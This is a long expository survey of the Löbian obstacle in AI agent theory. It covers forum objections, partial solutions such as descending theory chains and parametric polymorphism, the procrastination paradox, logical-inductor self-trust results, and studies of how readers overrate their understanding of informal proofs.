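Soares's walkthrough says that a theory one level above PA proves the general statement because it proves that PA is consistent. Consistency is too weak, since PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent still doesn't prove the general statement. The argument needs PA's soundness, which can be added as the reflection schema in the form that Fallenstein and Soares use: for every number n, if φ(n) is provable in PA, then φ(n). PA proves that it has a proof for every height, so PA plus the schema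 proves the general statement.

A larger problem is that the successor that uses PA can't approve a successor of its own that also uses PA, so each generation of agents relying on this method would have to use a weaker theory than the last. The workarounds researchers have proposed are attempts to stop this decline.

### Is the problem that some safe changes have no proof?

In a forum exchange about MIRI's research, a graduate student in a related field argued that the obstacle was an artefact of a naive strategy. The student described a program that picks its actions with one function and may replace it with another, where the condition for replacement might be a proof that utility will always be higher with the new function from some point on. Deciding this for arbitrary functions is probably impossible, the student wrote, but the AI can choose a function that is easy to reason about. It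 could, for example, divide the states of the world into finitely many groups and consider only which group can lead to which. Questions about such a simplified system are decidable, and similar methods have been very successful at checking complex software. Requiring a safety proof would exclude some safe changes that have no proof, but the student didn't think this was much of a restriction.

A participant in MIRI's workshops replied that this rule is where MIRI's research starts. The participant pointed out that the critic thought the scheme safe because the AI changes itself only when it has a proof that the change is safe, and what has a proof is true. The critic accepted this reasoning about the AI, but agreed that it "does not work" when the AI applies it to its successor. The Löbian obstacle is this failure, not the existence of safe changes that lack a proof or the fact that no program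 can decide the safety of every other program.

The reply also explained why the AI would need this reasoning. The builders of the first AI can't examine the millionth, which the 999,999th will design using principles nobody understands yet. They have to argue that if an AI builds only safe successors, those successors will do the same. The first AI isn't much smarter than its builders, so it has to be able to make the same argument.

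The reply correctly identified the obstacle. In the kitchen example, the problem is that the parent can't rule out a proof of safety for a harmful action. Safe actions that lack proofs are not part of the problem.

But the critic was also right that an AI may have other grounds for approving a change. The commenter who invented the kitchen example asked whether the safety module would reject replacing bubble sort, a slow way to sort a list, with the faster merge sort. It doesn't have to, because if T proves that the new program makes the same decisions as the old one in every situation, it follows without line 3 that the new program is no worse. This argument doesn't establish that either program is safe, and it doesn't cover a successor that will decide differently because it is smarter. But it does show that "the agent can't approve obviously safe changes" holds only for agents that must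 compare every change with a fixed fallback and have no better grounds for approval than the successor's reliance on proofs.

The two did not settle whether the obstacle matters in practice. The critic wanted a concrete example and said that everything they knew from program analysis suggested otherwise. The defender of the research could offer only toy models, since nobody can write down a real self-improving AI, but expected that such an AI would need something like formal proof to be confident enough about changes to itself. Both agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but the defender doubted that it could reach the required confidence. The kitchen's inventor added that experts in AI and automated proof had mostly ignored the obstacle or thought it unimportant, and took this as a sign that MIRI overrated it. The dispute is about whether real systems will rely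 on arguments like line 3, and it doesn't affect the derivation.

### Isn't it enough that the successor acts only on proofs?

A commenter on Soares's walkthrough proposed a shorter approach, in which the parent only has to establish that its successor will act only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and will build only agents with the same restrictions. The commenter's only worry was that these agents could never improve their logic.

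The commenter wants the parent to establish line 1, which T does prove, but the parent needs line 4. As Soares had stressed in the walkthrough, the parent has to get from "the child has proved the action good" to "the action is good". Similarly, a guard who admits only people with valid passes keeps burglars out only if no burglar has a pass.

The proposal works better as a rule for the designers to build in. Suppose they program every agent to accept any successor that satisfies the two restrictions, without a proof that the successor is safe. If T is sound, every ordinary action these agents take is safe, because it comes with a proof. The designers can see this from outside, so the agents don't have to. But the agents then favor one design instead of judging successors by what they will do. Fallenstein and Soares reject this at the start of their paper, because a self-improving AI may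 eventually want a very different architecture, such as one spread over many computers with no single agent in charge. The drawback that the commenter noticed is a case of the same restriction. Such agents might also keep passing a task to their successors without any of them ever doing it.

### Beliefs outside the logic

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post, considers an agent A that reasons in a logic L and builds an agent B that also reasons in L. The post accepts Löb's theorem and the proofs in the tiling draft, but denies that they create an obstacle. It argues that anyone who acts on the conclusions of L must already believe that these conclusions hold in the world. This belief can't be a theorem of L, but it applies to every valid proof in L, whoever found it. A can therefore rely on B's proofs as it relies on its own.

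A commenter kept asking what A would do differently. If the belief influences A's decisions, A in effect reasons in a stronger logic L′, which is L plus the statement that L is sound. A can then approve agents that use only L, but not agents that reason in L′ as A does. If the belief doesn't influence A's decisions, A is the same agent as in the tiling draft and still can't approve B.

The author answered that B doesn't need the belief. B only has to produce valid proofs in L, even if its other opinions are inconsistent. The author added that a definition of trust under which agents fail to trust themselves must be faulty, since people who doubted all their own reasoning would waste their time second-guessing. The commenter took trust to mean that A is willing to let B carry out a critical task. If A uses L′ and B uses only L, this is the old solution of building a successor with a weaker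 logic. If A is also limited to L, it can't decide to delegate. The author regarded making sure that B would do what it had promised as a separate problem.

The author and the commenter were talking about different kinds of trust. When B hands over a finished proof, A can check it and use the result, and the author is right that Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this. The author is also right that mathematicians rely on PA every day without having proved in PA that it is sound. But A has to decide whether to build B before B has found any proofs, so the belief must support a conclusion about all the proofs B might find, and that conclusion has to affect what A does. The commenter's objection applies here. A belief outside the logic allows A to build B, but B lacks that belief and can't use it to build an agent like itself.

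### A car that searches a million characters

Another forum discussion concerned a parable about a car that reasons its way onto the wrong route. The car looks for proofs of up to a million characters and acts on what it finds. In the original version, it looked for a proof that a sentence was consistent with its model of the world, then treated the sentence as true.

One reader objected that this rule is unsound. If T is consistent, Gödel's theorem provides a sentence G such that G and its negation are each consistent with T, so the rule could lead the car to accept both. The reader also noticed that the car's search always fails unless T is inconsistent, because a proof that some sentence is consistent with T would show that T itself is consistent. The parable's author hadn't thought of the step as a rule of deduction but agreed to change it, and the car now looks for a proof of the sentence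 itself.

The reader also objected that Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, so it doesn't apply to a car that stops searching for proofs at a million characters. The author cited Critch's bounded version of the theorem, but admitted not having studied it closely. Both had a point, since the bounded version covers the car only if a million characters exceeds the theorem's threshold.

The corrected car has no rule for trusting its own proofs. It goes wrong through Löb's theorem because, like the five-and-ten agent, it makes a certain sentence true by acting on a proof of it. The author pointed out that this works only for special sentences. "Pressing the button is safe" isn't one of them, since a robot doesn't make pressing the button safe by proving that it is and then pressing it. Here T doesn't prove the instance of the reflection schema that the parent needs, so the parent can't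 approve its successor.

A limit on the length of proofs changes the parent's position, though not in a very useful way. Suppose the successor accepts only proofs of up to a million characters, and none of these shows that pressing the button is safe. T can then prove that no such proof exists by checking every string up to that length. The parent could then approve the successor, but only by examining everything the successor might ever find, which the Vingean principle was meant to avoid. A single argument that worked for every limit at once would avoid this work, but it would amount to "if T proves that pressing is safe, then pressing is safe", which Löb's theorem rules out.

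## Partial solutions to the obstacle, and the procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 tiling draft is the main source for the Löbian obstacle, but they also claim a way around it. They write in the abstract that "By technical methods we demonstrate the possibility of avoiding this obstacle", then concede that these methods only partly address the underlying puzzles. Someone who knows the draft only through the illustrated series could miss this and remember an impossibility proof. A consistent theory cannot prove its own reflection schema, but an agent may be able to approve a successor with something weaker, and the methods differ in what they give up.

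### Counting down

The simplest method is a descending chain, in which each successor uses a weaker theory than its parent. Let T_0 be PA, and let T_(k+1) be T_k plus the reflection schema for T_k. An agent that uses T_100 can approve a successor that uses T_99, because T_100 proves that whatever T_99 proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T_98, and so on down to T_0.

The first agent therefore has 100 successors in a row. The hundredth uses plain PA and can't approve another agent that uses PA. It could build agents limited to a part of PA, but that only delays the end of the sequence. The successors can also prove less and less. For example, the 99th uses T_1 and can prove that the player always wins the hydra game, but the hundredth can't.

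Starting with a stronger theory does not remove the limit on the number of generations. Let T_ω be the theory that contains all of T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on. It proves the reflection schema for each of them, so an agent that uses T_ω can give its successor T_1,000,000 or any other theory on the list. But it has to choose one, and that choice fixes the number of generations that can follow.

An endless chain would need a different kind of construction, in which each of the theories W_0, W_1, W_2 and so on proves that the next is sound. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if all the theories in such a chain extend PA, they have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model contains extra objects besides the whole numbers, like the ∞ that was its own successor in the toy theory. Every theory in the chain is therefore false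 of the ordinary whole numbers, and so unsound.

Such chains exist if ZFC is consistent. Let W_n be PA plus the axioms "if no proof of a contradiction in ZFC has a code number up to n, then W_(n+1) is sound", with soundness written as a reflection schema. For any particular n, PA can prove that this condition holds by checking each number up to n, so W_n proves that W_(n+1) is sound.

W_0 is consistent, assuming ZFC is. If ZFC contained a contradiction, with code number N, the added axioms would be vacuous from N onwards, W_N would amount to plain PA, and the chain would be an ordinary countdown of sound theories. ZFC can therefore prove that if ZFC is inconsistent, W_0 is consistent. If W_0 were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that too, and so prove its own consistency, which a consistent ZFC can't do by Gödel's second theorem. The chain never ends, but none of its theories can prove that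 it isn't a very long countdown.

If the axioms state only that W_(n+1) is consistent, the same construction gives an endless chain of sound theories. Fallenstein published a chain of this kind in 2013. Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for some goals. Suppose the kitchen is a computable world, and the successor has proved that its plan will never press the red button there. If the plan did press the button at some step, a proof in the successor's theory could trace the computation to that step, and the theory would be inconsistent. So a parent that knows the theory is consistent can conclude that the plan never presses the button. It can't draw a similar conclusion from a proof that a plan will eventually press a button, because no finite computation can refute that claim.

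### One symbol for the number of steps left

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other main method, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use exactly the same theory. It adds to PA a symbol κ for a whole number that nobody specifies. Call the result T_κ. Its extra axioms are, for each formula φ:

- If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

This is a slightly weakened reflection schema, since a proof about κ guarantees the claim only for κ − 1. T_κ is sound whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axioms are vacuous. If κ is 1, they require the theorems of T_κ to hold for 0, which the previous case establishes. The same argument covers each larger number in turn.

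Suppose an agent takes an action only if T_κ proves "if I take this action, no harm occurs in the next κ steps", and otherwise shuts down harmlessly. It considers building a successor with the same rule. T_κ can argue as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to show.
2. If κ is above 0, building the successor takes one step, and the agent can check directly that this step is harmless.
3. The successor then acts only on a proof in T_κ that no harm occurs in the next κ steps. By the axiom, no harm occurs in the κ − 1 steps after the first.
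4. One step and κ − 1 steps make κ steps, so the agent may build the successor.

The successor and every agent after it can repeat the argument. Because T_κ is sound for every value of κ, the designers can conclude that no harm occurs within any given number of steps, and hence that none ever occurs. The agents can't conclude this, because setting κ to 0 turns T_κ back into PA, so any theorem of T_κ that doesn't mention κ is already a theorem of PA. The agents' trust in one another therefore supports only claims about κ steps, and the designers have to state the goal in that form.

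Fallenstein and Kumar transferred the idea to the higher-order logic HOL. Their reflection principle assumes a large cardinal, which provides a universe of sets big enough to interpret the inner copy of the logic. A successor that must approve its own successor needs another such universe inside its parent's, so each replacement uses up one cardinal. To avoid running out of cardinals, they propose "model polymorphism", which assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and treats an agent's level in the hierarchy as a variable, much like κ. A computer checks the reflection step, which is an advantage over a proof on paper, but the approach requires assumptions that ZFC can't prove if it is consistent.

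### Continue, quit or explode

In LaVictoire's model of an endless line of agents, all the agents search for proofs in PA, with no weaker theories or new axioms. Agent n, counting from 0, gets 0 if it quits and −10 if it explodes. If it continues, it gets 2^−n plus whatever the next agent gets. The rewards for continuing are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so the first agent gets 2 if everyone continues.

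Each agent works down a finite list of utilities and takes the first action that PA proves will yield at least that utility. Whether an agent trusts the next agent depends on what the next agent tests first.

Suppose agent 1 first tests whether exploding yields at least 5. PA is consistent, so the test fails and agent 1 does not explode. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove that exploding yields 5, and agent 1 would explode. Agent 0 can't prove in PA that this won't happen, since that would amount to proving PA consistent. For all it can prove, continuing might yield 1 − 10 = −9. But it finds a proof that quitting yields 0, so if 0 is on its list, it quits and forgoes the 2.

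Suppose PA proves that every agent first tests whether continuing yields some amount slightly below the true total. Let S be the sentence "every agent continues". If PA proves S, it also proves that each agent gets the full total by continuing. Every first test then succeeds, so every agent continues. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if S is provable, then S", and by Löb's theorem it proves S. The agents can trust each other because of Löb's theorem, as two copies of FairBot can.

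This trust is fragile. It survives if an agent first tests quitting for some positive amount no larger than the reward its predecessor gets for continuing, because if PA were inconsistent, the agent would then quit and its predecessor would still get that reward. It fails if any agent has to consider exploding before it reaches the right claim about continuing. Because the agents start with the highest utility, this happens whenever a list contains a number above the attainable total. For example, agent 1 can get at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. If it first tests whether it could get 3, it will consider whether exploding would yield 3, and agent 0 can no longer rely on it. So the designers need to know the best attainable result before they write the lists. LaVictoire concluded that such Löbian cycles don't seem to be a robust foundation for Vingean reflection.

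### The button that nobody presses

The procrastination paradox also has an endless line of agents. There is a button, and all the agents want is for one of them to press it at some time. It doesn't matter when. Let agent n use the theory W_n from the endless chain, in which each theory proves that the next is sound. Agent n waits if it finds a proof in W_n that a later agent presses the button, and otherwise presses it. W_n proves each of the following lines:

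1. If agent n + 1 waits, then W_(n+1) proves that an agent after n + 1 presses. This is in the agent's code.
2. W_(n+1) is sound. So if agent n + 1 waits, an agent after it presses.
3. If agent n + 1 does not wait, it presses.
4. Either way, an agent after n presses.

Line 4 is the proof that agent n was looking for, so agent n waits. The same argument works for every n, so no agent ever presses the button. Yet every theory in the chain proves that some agent will. This also proves the theorem about endless chains, since the argument assumes only that W_n contains PA and proves the next theory sound.

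The argument still works if the search has a time limit, unlike the first version of the five-and-ten argument. If agent n + 1 finds no proof in time, it presses, and line 3 needs nothing more. (The limit does have to grow slowly with n, because the proof has to contain the number n.)

Line 4 is false, so the theories are unsound, but they are still consistent. W_0 proves that some agent presses. By following each agent's search, it also proves that agent 1 doesn't press, that agent 2 doesn't press, and so on for every particular number. A contradiction would require all of these sentences at once, but a proof can use only finitely many, which always leaves a later agent who might press. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. In its nonstandard models an agent does press the button, but its number in the line is infinite, and the supposed countdown in the chain built from ZFC ends at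 such a number.

One commenter compared the paradox to a recursion that isn't well-founded, one that never reaches a base case. Each agent passes the claim back to its predecessor, but no agent ever makes it true. The commenter added that the button gets pressed if the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in an ordering of successors that must end. This is correct for agents that know about the ending. T_100 and its successors press the button in time because the last of them has no successor to rely on.

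Parametric polymorphism prevents procrastination in another way. The goal becomes "if κ > 0, an agent presses the button within the next κ steps". T_κ is sound when κ is 1, and waiting doesn't get the button pressed within one step, so T_κ can't prove that waiting achieves the goal. The agent therefore has to press now, even when waiting until tomorrow would be fine, unless the designers build some slack into the goal.

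Reflective oracles are vulnerable to the procrastination paradox although they don't use proofs. Suppose a program checks the agents in order from n onwards and outputs "yes" when it reaches one that presses the button. Agent n asks the oracle whether the program that starts at n + 1 is more than 50% likely to output "yes", and waits if so. If the oracle always answers that it is, nobody presses the button and the programs run forever. But a reflective oracle may treat a program that never halts as if it had output "yes", so these answers are allowed. A probabilistic logic by Christiano and colleagues, another candidate for agents that reason about themselves, also fails on this version of the problem.

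Some readers have questioned whether the procrastination paradox matters. One commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a forum post about the button, found the paradox hard to take seriously because so many reasoning systems fail on infinite decision problems that it seemed unreasonable to demand correct answers there. In another thread, somebody asked for a finite, real-life case in which such procrastination leads to bad actions. Someone replied that a human sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it immediately, so the formalism hasn't captured human reasoning. That overstates the case, because pressing the button on a set later day would also work, but a person would notice that any plan to wait must include a day for pressing it.

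The reply gave no finite example, and the doubt is partly justified. A deadline or a penalty for delay removes the paradox. If pressing the button loses 10% of its value with each step, leaving it to a later agent yields at most 0.9 times the value of pressing now, so an agent that maximizes value presses at once. The argument applies only to tasks with no deadline, no penalty for waiting and no last agent.

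### How narrow is the line?

Demski and Garrabrant write that a successful approach has to "walk the narrow line" between the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. They describe agents on the wrong side of it as trusting their future selves without reason, and add that these agents "will put off tasks forever". The methods so far compare like this:

| Theory the agents use | Successors an agent can approve | Can its proofs justify endless waiting? | Main cost |
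|---|---|---|---|
| PA for every agent, no additions | generally none that rely on proofs in PA | no | the Löbian obstacle |
| PA plus 100 reflection schemas, one fewer each time | 100 in a row | no | the chain ends |
| Endless chain, each theory proves the next sound | all | yes | every theory proves falsehoods |
| Endless chain, each theory proves the next consistent | all, for goals of the form "this never happens" | no | no trust about goals of the form "this happens at some time" |
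| T_κ for every agent | all, for goals stated in κ steps | no | the agents can't draw the conclusion for all time |

At least two known designs avoid both failures for goals about what must never happen, which include many safety goals. But for goals that only have to be reached at some time, the theorem about endless chains shows that full trust from each theory to the next always produces falsehoods.

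The phrase "without reason" can describe two different mistakes. A theory that includes its own reflection schema as axioms is inconsistent, by Löb's theorem, while one that includes the reflection schema for the next theory in an endless chain can be consistent but unsound. The phrase "will put off" is too strong for agents that accept any action with a valid proof. W_n also proves that pressing the button achieves the goal, so such an agent presses it if its suggester proposes pressing first. Fallenstein and Soares write more carefully that the faulty reasoning "allows" an agent to put off an important task forever.

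Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that limited models of Vingean reflection exist, but object that the results apply only to simple decision procedures such as satisficers, which accept any option that meets a fixed threshold. This limitation applies to most of the designs above, since an agent that accepts any provably safe action does not look for the best one.

### Trusting tomorrow's prices

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to reasoning with probabilities. Logical inductors provide a positive result of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. Take a sentence φ, a probability p and a later day. Let I be 1 if the price of φ on the later day is above p, and 0 if it is below. (Near p, I changes gradually, for the same reason that traders' orders have to.) Writing E for the inductor's expectation today,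 the theorem is

E(φ · I) ≥ p · E(I),

where φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, up to an error that vanishes as the days go by. The sentence, the probability and the later day may all vary with today's date if a program can compute them efficiently enough.

For example, suppose the inductor gives a 40% chance that the price of φ will be above 90% next year. It then gives a probability of at least about 36% that the price will be that high and φ is true. So if it learned only that its future self would be more than 90% confident in φ, it would be about that confident now, without needing to know what its future self will have computed. For beliefs, this is close to what Vingean reflection requires, and it is much more than a theory of arithmetic can establish about its own proofs.

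The theorem doesn't show that an agent would approve of its successor's actions. It is about one inductor's later prices, and a successor may use a different algorithm. It also holds in the limit, whereas an agent decides whether to rewrite itself on a particular day. Good beliefs don't guarantee good choices either, as the market that kept taking the five dollars shows. The inductor learns from what happens, so it has little evidence about actions it never takes, which usually include rewriting its own source code.

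Eisenstat proved a limited result about actions. His agent uses a logical inductor and receives a formula that gives the utility of any infinite sequence of actions. It considers letting another algorithm choose its actions for a fixed number of steps. Under certain assumptions, it eventually expects to do at least as well by choosing for itself. The published account of the proof spends more space on its weaknesses than on the proof:

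- The agent has to be able to compute the other algorithm's actions in advance. That excludes algorithms that look at the environment or at the inductor's prices, and with them most successors that anyone would want to build.
- The agent must already expect to choose well after a few steps in which something else chose for it. This comes close to assuming the trust that the proof is meant to establish.
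- The formula treats the actions as the only input, so the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
- The number of steps can't grow with time. The account compares this to swimming to a distant island that keeps receding. A swimmer may know that anyone who keeps swimming will arrive, but stay ashore because she doesn't fully trust herself at every single stroke.

### Trust as not wanting to interfere

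Demski has since turned to agents that reason with probabilities. In a forum reply he wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. Probabilistic results seemed strong enough to him, and he thought it better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to demand a safety proof for every action. When he advertised for collaborators, he knew of no one else from the earlier tiling work who was still pursuing it.

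*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) presents the first results of this programme as mathematical sketches. In the paper, the earlier agent (the trustor) trusts a trustee if it would not prefer to modify the trustee, given the opportunity. The agents follow updateless decision theory and maximize expected utility as judged from their prior. A self-modifying action fixes in advance what the agent will do in some other situation.

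In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Any policy that involves self-modification has the same outward effect as some policy without it, so if the world rewards only outward behaviour, the agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single computation makes every decision and no part of the agent has to trust another.

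The main theorem is about UDT 1.0, a version that chooses one action at a time. Such an agent can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second. Two greens pay 10 dollars, two reds pay 5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent expects to choose red the other time, it values pressing red at about 5 dollars and pressing green at about 0. It values an action that presses green now and forces green the other time at 10 dollars, so it prefers to modify itself.

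The theorem therefore needs assumptions that exclude such cases. Let m be an action that forces the agent to do b in another situation. The proof compares m with ordinary actions in four steps:

1. Taking m is worth the same as pretending to take it and then doing b anyway. This is a fairness assumption. It also helps that m may change only one choice and can't force further modifications.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of actions for the two situations.
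3. The best pair is worth no more than the best action now, given that the agent will later do "whatever belongs to the best pair". Demski and colleagues call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. What belongs to the best pair is also what the agent will choose on its own, and the agent knows this. So it expects as much from an ordinary action now as from m.

The red and green buttons violate step 4, because the agent that expects red chooses red on its own, even though green belongs to the best pair.

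The proof depends heavily on step 3. Suppose the agent now estimates that one later action is worth 8 and another is worth 6. Step 3 requires it to expect at least 8 from whichever action it will later judge best. If it thinks there is a 25% chance that it will miscalculate and choose the worse one, it expects only 7.5, and would rather force the better action now. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also point out that the proof uses expectations about the agent's own expectations, which an ordinary probability distribution can't handle without further work.

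The paper avoids the Löbian obstacle because the agent doesn't need a proof that its successor's actions are safe. In the earlier argument, the reflection schema would have guaranteed that the later self's reasoning leads to good results. Here, the paper assumes that the agent believes this, and the belief may be false. If each agent in a line wrongly expected a later one to press the button, none would want to modify another, so they would trust one another under this definition.

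*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note that cites the paper as "DHR25", tries to replace faith with learning. It first shows that an error in step 3 doesn't grow in the later steps. For example, if the agent expects 7.5 where the assumption requires 8, a modification can look better by at most 0.5. The note then has the agent act in an endless series of rounds, using the learning rule of Oesterheld and colleagues, in which hypotheses bid for the right to choose an action. The average error goes to zero, given some conditions on how the agent's estimates follow its actual rewards.

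The note still assumes that each modification changes a single choice, and it also needs a condition on how the two choices are related. In one version, the agent's choice in one situation must carry no information about its choice in the other. In a weaker version, the action it actually chooses must be the best one whatever it does in the other situation. The example of the red and green buttons fails both conditions, since green is best only if the other choice is green. Another approach requires the agent to explore, which works for repeated choices, but an agent can't try out a permanent rewrite and then undo it. Demski and colleagues make the related point that an agent can't learn the value of modifications that change it forever, because it never sees all their consequences. The note therefore weakens the assumption in step 3 considerably, but only for repeated decisions of a restricted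 kind.

### A proof with every change

The self-modifying interpreters in Amin's 2026 paper again use proofs, but require a separate one for each change. In the main example, a program called the kernel checks a proof, written in Lean, that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that programs that already worked keep their results.

Such guarantees hold across successive changes. If the first change preserves the results of all the original programs, and the second preserves those of all programs that worked after the first, then the original programs still give the same results after both. The same is true of a thousand changes, whoever proposes them. Amin considers the approach practical now because proof checkers have become usable at scale and language models can generate changes together with their proofs.

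The approach avoids the Löbian obstacle rather than solving it. The system only has to check the next proof, and the designers trust the kernel for their own reasons. The rules for accepting changes can change, but the kernel stays fixed. A parent agent that had to approve a new kernel using only the old kernel's logic would again need the reflection schema.

A reader had asked Demski about a similar idea, whether it might be enough to keep one level of a learning system fixed while the rest became very powerful. Demski was doubtful about systems whose learned algorithms nobody understands, because they might contain inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. Amin's interpreters avoid this problem because every change to the protected part has to pass through the gate. But the guarantee covers only what is proved, so a conservative extension can add a harmful new program as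 long as the old ones still give the same answers.

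## Evidence on what readers take from informal mathematics

A forum thread can show that a particular misunderstanding occurs. It can also expose a real gap in a summary, even if few readers noticed it. But it can't show how common a misunderstanding is, because only some readers post. For example, if ten of a chapter's 1,000 readers post the same mistake, the share who made it could be 1% if everyone who made it posted, or 50% if only one in fifty did.

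The readers who comment may also differ from those who don't. People who misunderstand something without noticing have no reason to ask about it, so threads probably overrepresent the confusions that readers are aware of. Praise is also hard to interpret. The reader who felt they understood MIRI's research for the first time may or may not have understood it.

The most relevant experiments on how often people make mistakes used household devices, medical texts and university mathematics. None tested readers of the illustrated series or other texts on agent theory, so applying the results to those readers involves some guesswork.

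### Overrating one's grasp of a mechanism

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people think they understand mechanisms. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated their understanding of 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, they gave lower ratings. In two of the studies, the drop was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49), a medium effect by the usual convention in psychology.

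Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta). A theorem's statement is like a fact, which one either remembers or doesn't, while its proof is like a mechanism, because each step depends on earlier ones. If the pattern carries over, readers can judge fairly well whether they remember Löb's theorem, but overrate their grasp of how it makes an agent take the five. This is a conjecture, since the participants explained devices and not proofs.

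*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests, as one possible cause, that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A reader who knows that "Löb's theorem makes the agent take the five" knows what the theorem does in the story, and may mistake this for knowing the proof.

Newer experiments find the effect again but make it harder to interpret. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, recruited 240, 327 and 264 people online for three experiments, whose plans they had registered in advance. Participants rated six items, explained one of them, and rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom and explained nothing. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

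| Experiment | The item people explained | The items they did not explain | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.99 to 3.60 | 3.99 to 3.45 | none |
| 2 | 3.47 to 3.11 | 3.47 to 3.03 | 3.56 to 3.37 |
| 3 | 4.07 to 3.86 | 4.01 to 3.59 | 4.10 to 3.95 |

In the second experiment, people who had only copied a text showed about half of the drop. Trying to explain a zipper also lowered people's ratings for helicopters about as much as for zippers. So the usual account, that explaining something reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of it, is incomplete. People may simply become more modest. The effects for the explained item were also small, at d = 0.20, 0.19 and 0.11. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, likewise found the illusion for devices, in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

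The evidence on technically able readers is mixed. Gaviria and Corredor tested 255 college students on historical events, and in an exploratory analysis, students who reasoned more analytically showed less of the illusion. People who have read a lot of logic might therefore be better at noticing what they don't know. But Gaviria and Corredor also cite Fisher and Keil's finding that graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, though not everyday topics. A programmer reading about a twelve-line agent is close to their own field, so Fisher and Keil's finding predicts more overconfidence.

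Two recent essays extend the discussion to scientists. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that belief in an authority can strengthen the illusion, if people mistake the authority's shallow explanation for a deep one. Readers of the illustrated series might make this mistake because its authors work on the technical problems themselves. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, answers that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and recommends formal modelling to find out where understanding fails. Neither essay reports an experiment on readers, but one case in the forum threads fits Heck's advice. The reader who wrote out the five-and-ten argument in six lines found the missing step by doing much the same task that Rozenblit and Keil set their participants.

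### Easy texts and confident readers

A reader who overrates their understanding has less reason to open a technical paper. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer and colleagues had people without medical training read texts that argued for causal claims about medical issues. One version used many technical terms, and the other replaced them with familiar words. The issue was equally complex in both, so readers needed expertise to judge the claim reliably in either version. Readers of the easy version agreed with the claims more, had more confidence in their judgment and were less inclined to consult an expert.

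*A new dimension of simplified science communication* reviews the experiments that followed over about a decade. In several, non-experts found the easier texts more credible and felt more able to judge a claim on their own after reading them. In many, they also had less desire to consult an expert.

An informal survey might have the same effect, making readers feel that they can judge whether a claim about proof-searching agents is true without reading the papers. But the comparison has two weaknesses. A reader who knows some logic can check a proof line by line, as several commenters on the drawn chapters did, whereas a layperson can't check a medical claim by thinking about it. Also, Scharrer and colleagues changed only the wording of their texts, while an informal summary of a theorem may also omit a condition, which readers then can't evaluate.

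*Generics in science communication* comes closer to this second problem. Laypeople rated scientific conclusions as more generalizable, credible and important than experts did. Most of these laypeople had undergraduate degrees, often in scientific fields, which suggests that a general scientific education doesn't teach people to infer the unstated limits of a result. Someone who reads that no program can compute coherent probabilities for "sound theories" may not ask which theories are meant. However, the participants judged empirical conclusions, where exceptions are normal. Mathematically trained readers may be more used to asking what conditions a theorem requires.

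### Testing whether someone understands a proof

Only a test can show what readers understood, because self-ratings measure their confidence. In *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012) propose a model with several dimensions for such tests. It separates knowing what a theorem states from knowing why it holds and where the proof uses its assumptions. They started from an earlier model of how pupils read proofs in school geometry.

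For the five-and-ten argument, questions of this kind might be:

- Which line connects a proof to an action? (The first, "if P is provable, the agent takes the five".)
- Where does the argument need the theory to be consistent? (Nowhere.)
- Why doesn't the mirror-image argument make the same agent take the ten? (A consistent theory can't rule out a proof for the five.)
- What does the agent do if it stops searching after a hundred characters? (It finds no proof and takes the ten.)

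A reader who remembers only that "by Löb's theorem, the agent takes the five" can't answer any of these questions. Jozdien and Rischel raised the third under the drawn chapter. The fourth is hard to answer even from the chapter, because its short argument leaves out the limit on the search.

Such questions are difficult even for students who have the whole proof in front of them. In *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a lecturer describes writing multiple-choice questions like these for a third-year analysis course. The average score was around 75%. This is one lecturer's experience with one course, and without a comparison group it can't show whether a formal proof teaches more than an informal summary. It does suggest that students can read a proof without fully understanding it.

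A direct test would be straightforward. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to read either the drawn chapter or the line-by-line proof, ask both groups how confident they are, and then ask questions like those above. Unlike a comment thread, the test would include readers who never post, so it could estimate how many readers hold each misunderstanding.

### Jaffe and Quinn against Thurston

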